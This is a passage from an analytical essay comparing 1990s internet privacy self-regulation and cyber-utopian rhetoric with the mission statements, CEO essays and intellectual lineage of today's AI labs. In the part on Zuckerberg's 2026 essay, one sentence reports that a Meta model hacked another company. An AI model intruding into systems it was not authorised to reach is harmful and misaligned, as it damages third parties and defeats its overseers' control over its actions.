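The bill that got furthest was Senator Ernest Hollings's Online Personal Privacy Act, which his committee approved in May 2002. *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate* (Gaudin, 2002) reported that it was still waiting for a debate in September, and *Internet Privacy* (Smith, 2002) records no further action that year.

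The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In June 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican proposal that supporters presented as an alternative to Europe's regulations (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). The bill would replace 22 state laws with one national standard. Critics say it would weaken stronger protections such as California's (*US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*, 2026).

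### Programmes that came and went

Industry programmes were supposed to make the law unnecessary. Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant, and Pam Dixon, who runs the campaign group the World Privacy Forum, found in *Many Failures* (2011) that companies set up programmes quickly when the Commission or Congress threatened to act, and let them fade when the threat passed.

| Programme | Started | What became of it |
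|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group, for firms selling information that identifies or locates people | 1997 | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of companies and trade associations | 1998 | Last substantive activity in 2001 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal, from the Better Business Bureaus | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007, then disappeared |
| Network Advertising Initiative, for companies placing adverts across many sites | 1999 | Down to two members by 2002; revived around 2008 |
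| Privacy Leadership Initiative, founded by large companies including IBM and Ford | 2000 | Handed its work to others in 2002 |

The case histories in the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* suggest that at least some of these groups existed mainly to avoid regulation. When the Individual Reference Services Group closed, its lawyer said that the 1999 financial privacy law now regulated its members' information. But that law had passed almost two years earlier, and it covered banks and other financial companies, not firms that sell information for finding people. The Privacy Leadership Initiative appeared in June 2000, a month after the Commission asked for legislation, and soon announced a $30–40 million campaign to show consumers how to protect their own privacy.

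Internet companies' share prices also collapsed in 2000 and 2001, so some members may have left to save money. But that can't fully explain the changes in membership. When the Commission scheduled a new meeting on targeted advertising in 2007, several companies joined the Network Advertising Initiative or said they would. The following year the group rewrote its rules and, for the first time, asked the public to comment on them. Online advertising was a bigger business by then, but the timing suggests that the companies were also responding to renewed attention from regulators.

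Gellman and Dixon are campaigners, and they count a programme's disappearance as a failure in itself, though a group might reasonably close once it has done its job. When these groups closed, most websites still fell short of the four principles, and no general law had replaced the programmes.

The Network Advertising Initiative also had a free-rider problem. Advertisers pay more for targeted adverts, so a network that lets people opt out gives up some income. A rival outside the group keeps that income and still benefits if the group's existence persuades Congress not to regulate the industry. Once Congress lost interest, even members had little to gain by staying.

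The group's rules had other weaknesses. The companies drafted them with the Commission's support but without consulting the public. People who didn't want targeted adverts had to store a small file, an "opt-out cookie", in their browser, so anyone who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their opt-out. The rules required checks on members, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that any took place.

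Officials still kept returning to self-regulation. In 1999 the Commission called it "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of protecting privacy online because the technology was changing so fast, which was also one of the Framework's arguments. In 2000 the Commission found self-regulation insufficient, but in 2010 its staff suggested that a robust version might still be an alternative to legislation. Gellman and Dixon attribute this partly to short memory and partly to the Commission's weak powers, since it couldn't write general privacy rules and had little else to offer. Commercial interest is enough to explain the companies' behaviour. If faith in the internet's ability to govern itself mattered, it did so mainly among the officials who kept giving companies more time.

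### Seals and signals

TRUSTe had better safeguards on paper than most of these groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Barlow co-founded, and an industry consortium launched it as a non-profit in June 1997. Companies that agreed to its privacy rules could show its seal on their sites. TRUSTe planted traceable entries in the companies' databases to check whether they honoured removal requests, and could send in outside auditors if it suspected a breach. By May 2000 more than 1,200 sites had signed up. But in the Commission's survey that year, only 8 per cent of the random sample displayed a privacy seal of any kind, compared with 45 per cent of the busiest sites.

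TRUSTe depended on the companies it judged. Esther Dyson, a technology commentator who had been central to setting it up, said in 2002 that its board "ended up being a little too corporate, and didn't have any moral courage" (quoted by Smith from Wired.com). In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman compared TRUSTe's list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that assessed websites. He classed 5.4 per cent of the certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the other sites in his comparison. TRUSTe may not have made any site less honest, since a seal is most useful to sites that people have reason to distrust, and lax checks would attract them. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008.

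Engineers hoped software could do better. The World Wide Web Consortium, the standards body that had welcomed the Framework, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences in 2000. Websites would describe their privacy policies in code, and browsers would block cookies from sites whose policies the visitor found unacceptable. Nobody checked whether the code was accurate, or even valid. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined more than 33,000 sites that used a short form of the code and found errors on 11,176 of them. Thousands had copied the same invalid code, which people had recommended for getting around cookie blocking in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Internet Explorer let the cookies through in 98 per cent of the invalid cases.

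Do Not Track was simpler. The browser would send each website a signal asking it not to track the visitor. The Consortium brought advertisers, privacy campaigners and regulators together to agree on how sites should respond. For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed some of the people involved. After more than two years, the group still had no settled definition of "tracking". The Consortium's engineers were used to settling technical questions, but this dispute was over whether a large part of the advertising business was legitimate. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its new browser would send the signal by default. Tene and Hughes think this may have ended a process that had already stalled.

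Do Not Track failed even though the industry wasn't writing the rules alone. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who took part in the talks, told Tene and Hughes that governments liked such talks because they were "so easy to call for". Campaigners could object, but their presence gave advertisers no reason to accept a standard that would cost them money. Advertisers could wait, because no law would take effect if the talks collapsed. Any pledge that a company can drop without penalty has the same weakness, including those AI companies have made about safety.

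### Research that depended on permission

The Commission could survey privacy policies because they were public. Much of what a social media platform does is hard to see from outside, so researchers often need its data to check its claims.

Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that around 2017, when he co-founded Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, companies had realised that their products might do serious harm and had begun to let outside researchers in. No American law required companies to give this access, and they later withdrew much of it. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how political advertisers targeted people. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data feed and began to charge up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle,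 a tool researchers had used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

Companies can have good reasons to limit researchers' access to their data. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with random numbers in place of users' names, and reporters still identified one of the users. That risk justifies controls on who sees the data, but a company being studied has an interest in making them too strict. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to platform data for studying risks to society, so access there no longer depends only on a company's goodwill.

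### Rubinstein's case for co-regulation

Rubinstein accepts most of the criticisms of voluntary programmes but argues for co-regulation rather than having government write all the rules. Under co-regulation, an industry writes rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. He compares three schemes with different amounts of government involvement.

The government did little more than praise the Network Advertising Initiative's rules. It helped write the rules of the second scheme, the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, but hardly anyone enforced them. Under the agreement, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. Reviews in 2004 and 2008 found companies whose published policies left out some of the principles, and others that claimed to be members after dropping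 off the official list. The Federal Trade Commission didn't bring its first enforcement case until 2009. The following year, Germany's data protection authorities told exporters to check their American partners for themselves.

The scheme that worked best came from the 1998 children's privacy law. An industry body can write its own guidelines, but the Commission approves them only if they are at least as strict as the law and include independent checks and effective incentives to comply. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the law. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, which the advertising industry had founded in 1974, got its guidelines approved in 2001. It reported on almost 200 cases between 2000 and 2008, most of which came from its own monitoring. In all of them, the company agreed to change its practices. One case it referred to the Commission ended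 in a $400,000 settlement. The Commission brought only 15 cases under the law over roughly the same period.

The children's law also largely removes the free-rider problem, because a company that stays out of the scheme still has to obey the law. But Rubinstein admits that companies therefore gain little by joining, and fewer than 100 had done so across the four approved programmes. The guidelines mostly repeated the law, so they offered little of the flexibility that was supposed to be self-regulation's great advantage. The programmes also didn't have to publish their compliance reviews. Rubinstein proposes better rewards for companies that join, tougher treatment for those that don't, and an approach borrowed from environmental policy, where regulators and companies negotiate agreements about results.

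Gellman and Dixon agree that the children's scheme shows fewer signs of failure than the others, and mention that consumers had a formal say in it. They doubt it will spread, because companies have mainly used self-regulation to avoid laws, and this kind requires a law.

Rubinstein's evidence for success comes largely from one programme, and he says the other three are harder to assess. The law itself probably accounts for much of that success, but the Review Unit added far more checking than the Commission managed alone. Although the Unit had only about ten members, it monitored children's websites whether or not they belonged.

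## How do AI developers' promises compare with those of the early internet?

Companies that regulate themselves are asking the public to trust their intentions. AI labs have stated theirs, first in mission statements and later in long essays by their chief executives. These can be compared with what the internet's promoters wrote.

### The missions

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with nearly $1 billion in funding. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the press release in which the company's founders said they wanted to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They also thought AI should extend individual people's wills and, "in the spirit of liberty", be distributed as widely and evenly as was safe.

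Barlow might have written the phrase about liberty, but he would not have written the warning that came with it. OpenAI's founders found it "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if people built or used human-level AI badly, as quoted at the time in The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*.

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Most definitions of AGI describe AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, but the Charter defined it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee, to put someone else's interests first, but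 humanity cannot take OpenAI to court, so this was a statement of intent.

OpenAI's Charter makes a promise that has no parallel in the letters Google's and Facebook's founders wrote to investors. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, so it could easily avoid the promise, but keeping it would mean giving up the lead.

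As a non-profit, OpenAI also had to describe its mission each year to the US tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024 and found six versions of the mission.

| Filing | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing a financial return. It wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, work within a larger community and openly share its plans. |
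| 2018 | Drops the larger community and the open sharing |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole"; "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will now build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it. "Most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits", and AI now has the potential for a "profound, positive impact". |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity"; "the company's goal" becomes "our goal" |
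| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The last version of OpenAI's mission statement appears in its *Form 990* (2025), which is dated November 2025 and bears the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim noticed that the word "safely" had been removed (Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes his view that OpenAI was putting its profits ahead of the safety of its products. "Safely" first appeared in 2022, not in every earlier filing as Gioino writes, though all the versions before then mentioned "safe AI technology". OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

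When OpenAI restructured as a business, it kept its most general mission statement, almost unchanged from the 2018 Charter, and dropped its more specific promises. An outsider could have checked whether OpenAI shared its plans, spread AI's benefits evenly or did without financial returns, but hardly anyone could check whether AGI "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim is right that this makes the company's boards harder to hold to account.

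Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, added five commitments: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat the promise to stop and help a rival, but expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under adaptability, he promised to be open about when and why the principles change. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets this as reserving the right to change course. That is fair, but a company is easier to criticise when it announces changes than when it makes them in a tax form.

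Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Facebook's old mission, to make the world "more open and connected", was also grand, but progress toward it was easier to measure because people could count the connections.

### The essays

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) is the closest of the recent texts to the free-market side of 1990s internet utopianism. Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now invests in start-ups, wrote that markets "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned", a line Jim Sleeper quotes in an essay for Commonweal. Andreessen also argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

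Altman's "The Intelligence Age" followed in September 2024. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, might arrive "in a few thousand days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* reports that he expected its achievements to include "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics".

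A few weeks later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long as Altman's essay and far more detailed. Amodei guessed that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, prevent or cure most diseases and double the human lifespan. He also hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting victory of liberal democracy over authoritarian rule.

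Mark Zuckerberg signed Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, presenting superintelligence for all as the next step after putting computers and the internet "in everyone's pockets and on our desks". He wrote that Meta's mission had always been to put power in people's hands, though in 2012 he described it as openness and connection. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company.

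Zuckerberg makes an argument about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He says nobody will adopt an AI agent they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This part of his argument repeats the old mistake of treating wide use as evidence of safety. Facebook's growth in Myanmar showed that people found it useful, but it didn't show the danger to the Rohingya.

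### Four shared moves

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how Altman and Amodei make their cases. It uses the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared, publicly performed vision of a good future achieved through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept to study how governments present projects such as nuclear power. Barkett applies it to AI labs, which also shape public expectations but do not answer to voters.

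Barkett chose these two essays because both were written by chief executives for the general public and appeared within weeks of each other, though the two companies compete and differ in their attitudes to risk. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text's wording includes, leaves out and takes for granted. Barkett read each essay separately, then looked for features they shared despite their differences in length and style, and found four.

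1. **Disclaiming prophecy while prophesying.** Amodei opens by explaining why he has usually avoided talking about AI's benefits. He doesn't want to sound like a propagandist, and he dislikes leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then forecasts the end of most disease.
2. **Treating AGI as inevitable.** Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and presents the Intelligence Age as the next in line. He sums up decades of research and investment in three words, "deep learning worked", as if no one had made any choices. Amodei writes that democracy and the rule of law are "where humanity was already headed", and that AI will get people there faster.
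3. **Conceding risk inside an optimistic frame.** Altman admits that AI will change jobs, then says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Amodei discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the slowness of physical experiments and the shortage of data. Barkett thinks this mainly makes the forecasts look like calculations.
4. **Implying that the firm is indispensable.** Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors. The word "we" slides between humanity and the company, and a future that depends on advanced AI also depends on whoever builds it.

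Rivals have good reason to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the two companies sound alike at least partly because they share the same position. Firms that want to build a risky, lightly regulated technology need a story that justifies their being in charge. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also explain some of the similarity.

The evidence for the four moves is uneven. For the first, disclaiming prophecy, Barkett quotes Altman admitting that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". That is a concession about risk and belongs under the third move, so Amodei is the only clear case of the first. Amodei also qualified his claim about democracy, calling it a tendency if not an inevitability. Barkett counts a caveat as genuine if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's five limits seem to meet that test, because they are part of why he guesses at a tenfold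 speed-up in biology, though he wouldn't rule out more.

The analysis also relies on one reader's interpretation of two texts, and no second reader checked whether the same rhetorical moves stood out. Barkett does not include a comparable company whose leader writes differently, and says the analysis cannot show whether anyone found the essays persuasive.

### The same test on the 1990s

The four moves would be more informative if they distinguished AI labs from other promoters, or linked the labs specifically to promoters of the internet. They could be tested on Barlow's Declaration and on Bill Gates's writing about personal computers and the internet, which the historian Kate Flach discusses in TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025). Zuckerberg's 2026 essay adds a third AI company to the comparison.

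| Move | Barlow, 1996 | Gates, 1995–96 | Zuckerberg, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaims prophecy | Only in his covering e-mail | No | No |
| Treats the technology as inevitable | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Concedes risk inside optimism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implies the firm is indispensable | No firm to promote | For the PC industry | Says it outright |

Barlow called the network an act of nature, and Zuckerberg writes that the "arc of human civilization" has bent towards giving people more power. Gates assumed computers would spread when he warned in 1996 that poor, rural, minority and ageing communities might be "left behind".

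Gates conceded risk in a way especially close to Zuckerberg's. Gates feared a widening "information gap" between social classes, and his remedy was for technology companies, governments and charities to put computers and free internet access in schools and libraries. Zuckerberg accepts that AI could help hackers, and his main remedy is for everyone to have AI that is good at security. Both see the danger as too few people having the product. Each may be partly right, since the poor did need access and defenders do need good tools. But this reasoning makes it hard to recognise harm that comes from using the product.

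Every text presents its technology as inevitable and concedes some risk, but promotional writing for older technologies, such as railways, probably did the same. Winner lists earlier technologies that people once hailed as liberating, and Barkett places the essays in a tradition much older than the internet. These two features are therefore poor evidence that AI labs have inherited anything specific from the 1990s. The claim that one's company is indispensable seems to depend on having a company, and Barlow, who had none, pictured a world that no one in particular would run.

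Amodei's careful disclaimer is the least common element of these promises. He seems to have known that his readers had heard such promises before. Barlow became similarly cautious late. In 2016 he told *The Economist* that, had he known what was coming, he would have been "a bit more humble" about people online making their own rules to deal with bad behaviour.

### Promises without a date

A promise is useful as evidence about its maker only if someone can eventually check it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI are "nearly impossible to verify in the present" because they concern a transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Ordinary hype is about a product, and disappointment follows if the product fails. This "deep hype" can sustain attention and investment for much longer.

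The paper covers nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive, how it will make money, and its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the work it could do, but OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition based on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI could help cure terrible diseases and find new energy sources, after which people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

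The predicted dates are nearly as hard to test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Legg's forecast has a deadline, but a 50 per cent chance is compatible with either outcome, and Amodei's has no deadline.

This criticism of the grandest promises is sound, but it also applies to those of the early internet. Barlow gave no dates, and neither did Zuckerberg when he predicted in 2012 that sharing would make governments more accountable. Researchers could test those claims once the internet had spread. Some AI promises will become testable in the same way. Zuckerberg now predicts that AI will bring more employment over time, and economists can check that without agreeing on what AGI means.

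Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as technically infeasible. Some researchers already disagreed in 2023, and the claim is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. The complaint about vague promises doesn't depend on that claim, because developers can make vague promises about feasible technology too.

### Who the promises are for

Flach sees a different contrast with the 1990s, when companies had to persuade families to bring the internet into their homes. In 1997 only about 40 per cent of American homes had a PC, while 98 per cent had a television, so manufacturers sold "Web TV", a television with internet access. A representative of one company said it would bring "the family together again". AI companies instead tell employers that they will fall behind unless their staff use AI, and the workers who have to use it may be the ones it replaces.

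Flach acknowledges that about 75 per cent of OpenAI's revenue came from consumer subscriptions, but argues that the company was turning to business customers because subscriptions could not cover its costs. OpenAI had told investors it expected to lose $44 billion before making a profit in 2029. The contrast also varies between companies. Meta aims its pitch at households, promising free "personal superintelligence" to billions of people, and Zuckerberg criticises other labs for building AI for companies and governments. The internet of the 1990s also had a business side, and the White House framework of 1997 was about electronic commerce.

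Where Flach is right, the difference makes AI more like the later platforms than the early internet providers. A family that disliked its internet service could cancel it. Facebook's paying customers were advertisers, not users, and a worker whose employer buys an AI system is in a similar position to those users. In both cases, the buyer may be satisfied while the user is worse off.

Attitudes toward government have also changed. Barlow told governments to leave the internet alone. Altman now writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just" by AI labs, and Zuckerberg wants labs to give the US government early versions of new models. But Zuckerberg also warns, in an argument that would have been familiar in 1997, that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

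### Are the warnings marketing?

The clearest difference is that AI leaders warn their own product could be catastrophic. Barlow worried about governments and Gates about people without computers, but neither suggested the network itself might ruin society.

Several critics think the warnings help to sell AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that enthusiasts and people who fear extinction both make AI look more powerful than it is. It says fear encourages adoption, feeds the idea of an arms race with China and reduces the political debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such fears "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for imagined threats that distract from present problems. On this view, warnings also present the companies as responsible enough to be in charge.

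Zuckerberg, a competitor, says he does not understand why anyone who believes that AI will eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". The usual answer, found in OpenAI's Charter, is that the company has to be at the cutting edge to influence what happens because advocacy alone "would be insufficient". This argument is coherent but very convenient for a company that wants to build AI.

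There is good evidence that many of the speakers mean what they say. OpenAI's founders gave their warning in 2015, when they ran a non-profit with nothing to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has called for AI development to be shut down, so he is unlikely to be promoting it. In 2026 more than a thousand AI researchers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, summed up their message as "We wish we had a brake pedal." Sleeper describes the signatories as employees of the top AI companies.

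People do not usually try to sell a product by asking a government for the means to slow down their own employer. The evidence that chief executives are sincere about risk is weaker. Amodei gave "leverage" and the fear of sounding like propaganda as reasons for concentrating on risk, so his emphasis was partly a decision about communication. Altman has become less worried about at least one danger. OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that let anyone run that early language model. In 2026 he called that worry "misplaced", which may be honest hindsight but also suits a company that now releases products constantly.

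The AI Now Institute mainly objects to the effect of developers' warnings of catastrophe, which can attract investors and distract from ordinary harms even when they are sincere. But the institute does not measure how much investment or adoption the warnings have caused, and the distraction is not complete, since Altman's 2026 principles also mention "local harms" and "corrosive societal effects".

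Belief better explains the motives of AI developers' staff, and it explains at least part of their leaders' motives. Turner reached a similar view of the people he met at Google and Facebook.

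## Does the culture of AI labs descend from the culture of the early internet?

If many people at AI labs believe in their mission, that belief may come from the internet culture of the 1990s, as several critics argue. People can sound alike without having learned from each other, so a claim of descent needs evidence of people, money or organisations that connect the two groups.

### From the Extropians to the labs

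The best-documented connection is through the Extropians, a small group of futurists who gathered in California around the magazine *Extropy*, launched in 1988, and later around an e-mail list. They wanted to use technology to end ageing, settle space and turn people into something more than human. They had much in common with Barlow. *Wired* profiled them in 1994, and an early list of their principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that good rules emerge without anyone in charge.

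In a 2024 paper on this lineage, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres identify Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as Extropians in the 1990s, according to a summary by Globaia, an educational website. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject of superintelligent AI to a wide audience. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of such AI. Within a few years he decided that it would probably destroy humanity unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on clear thinking, and their readers formed the rationalist community, centred on the website LessWrong.

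This small group influenced the founding of at least two AI labs. Peter Thiel, the first outside investor in Facebook, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also made the barbed remark that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI, which Yudkowsky had been warning people against. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, leaves out the barb and writes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

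Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason, started separately among charity evaluators and Oxford philosophers in the late 2000s. Its members later took up AI risk and supplied much of the money for work on it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who credits Yudkowsky's essays with convincing him that AI could be dangerous, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The next round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

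These links are real, but the Extropians' beliefs changed as they were passed on. The safety community kept their conviction that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else. It largely dropped their optimism, and Yudkowsky abandoned spontaneous order so completely that he now wants governments to ban the technology. The optimism survived among accelerationists such as Andreessen, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Both camps therefore inherited some of the Extropians' beliefs, but they disagree about almost everything a government might do about AI.

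### Executives from the platforms

AI labs have a more direct connection with the social media companies, because the same people have worked for both or invested in both.

| Person | Internet company | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Co-founded Facebook | Invested in Anthropic in 2021; main funder of Open Philanthropy |
| Bret Taylor | Chief technology officer of Facebook, later chair of Twitter | Has chaired OpenAI's board since 2023 |
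| Mike Krieger | Co-founded Instagram | Became Anthropic's chief product officer in 2024 |
| Fidji Simo | Ran the Facebook app | Joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its applications business |
| Dave Willner | Facebook's first head of content policy | Headed trust and safety at OpenAI, 2022–23 |

A company that sells an app to hundreds of millions of people needs staff who have done it before, so these appointments are weak evidence of ideology. Most of the people in the table also made their careers after the utopian 1990s, at companies that already had a business model. They may instead have brought a way of working, including the habit of judging a product by how much people use it.

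Willner had helped write Facebook's first rules on what users could post, and he knew how those rules had failed. Hiring him gave OpenAI some of the knowledge of earlier mistakes that critics say AI companies lack, though he stayed for only about a year and a half.

### The TESCREAL dispute

Gebru and Torres think a single bundle of ideologies drives the race to build AGI. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes about enhancing human beings, creating superhuman intelligence and spreading through space. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. According to *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, published by the news site Truthdig, they came up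 with the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the site.

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. She then founded the research institute DAIR, whose page *The TESCREAL Bundle* states the TESCREAL paper's thesis that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

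Part of their evidence is historical. Bostrom, for example, sent a racist message to the Extropians' list in 1996, which he repudiated and apologised for in 2023. The rest is about the reasoning longtermism allows. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, point to Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If each of those lives counts as much as a living person's, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would save an expected 10⁴⁰ lives. About 8 × 10⁹ people are alive today, so any harm to them would look trivial by comparison. Torres fears that people who think like this will accept almost any harm for the sake of a future paradise.

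In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, for instance that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both hold these assumptions. But Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech and still have different politics. Someone can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the stars, but Torres tends to treat everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them.

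Brennan also says that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the extreme arguments. Philosophers usually treat such calculations with tiny probabilities as a paradox to solve, not as advice, and the people who worry most about AI think the danger is large and close, so they don't need astronomical numbers to justify their concern. Large effective altruist funders also pay for work that helps people now, such as preventing malaria. On this account, the real disagreement is over whether AI will soon threaten human survival, because people who expect it to do so within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think about trillions of possible future people.

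Brennan's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, and it too quickly treats Bankman-Fried's fraud as a crime that any large movement might produce. But its main objection holds. Globaia, in summarizing the paper, also concedes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. That makes the claim hard to test, since an engineer who has never heard of cosmism isn't evidence for or against it. Gebru and Torres are right that some of AGI's most influential advocates came out of the Extropian movement. But they haven't shown that eugenics, or any single ideology, explains why thousands of people now build these systems, since high salaries and scientific curiosity would also explain it.

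Some figures from 1990s cyberculture are critical of its supposed descendants. R.U. Sirius edited *Mondo 2000*, a psychedelic technology magazine that came before *Wired*. In 2023 he joined Torres in critiquing the eccentricities of the rationalists (Torres and Sirius, 2023, in *TESCREALism*).

### Poems, novels and cybernetics

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" takes its title from a counterculture poem, Richard Brautigan's "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". Brautigan published it in 1967, and a small San Francisco press gave copies away. The poem looks forward to a "cybernetic meadow" where animals and computers live in harmony and people no longer have to work. Readers disagree about whether Brautigan was sincere.

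The title of Amodei's essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", is weak evidence that AI lab culture descends from early internet culture. The phrase had already appeared in the titles of a British television documentary and a book on robots, and he may have chosen it because it fitted. In the same essay he cites the novels of Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist, as an example of good values. Boucher and McAvan show how widely AI leaders share this taste. Banks wrote about the Culture, a society of plenty run by benevolent superintelligent machines, and Hassabis has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Elon Musk's SpaceX has named the floating platforms on which its rockets land after Culture spaceships. Hassabis is a Londoner who designed video games and studied neuroscience, and his ideas can be explained without tracing them to Californian communes.

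The historian Jill Lepore proposes another ancestry. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (Hedges, 2026), she connects Silicon Valley's leaders with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run society, and with the science fiction and comic books they read when young.

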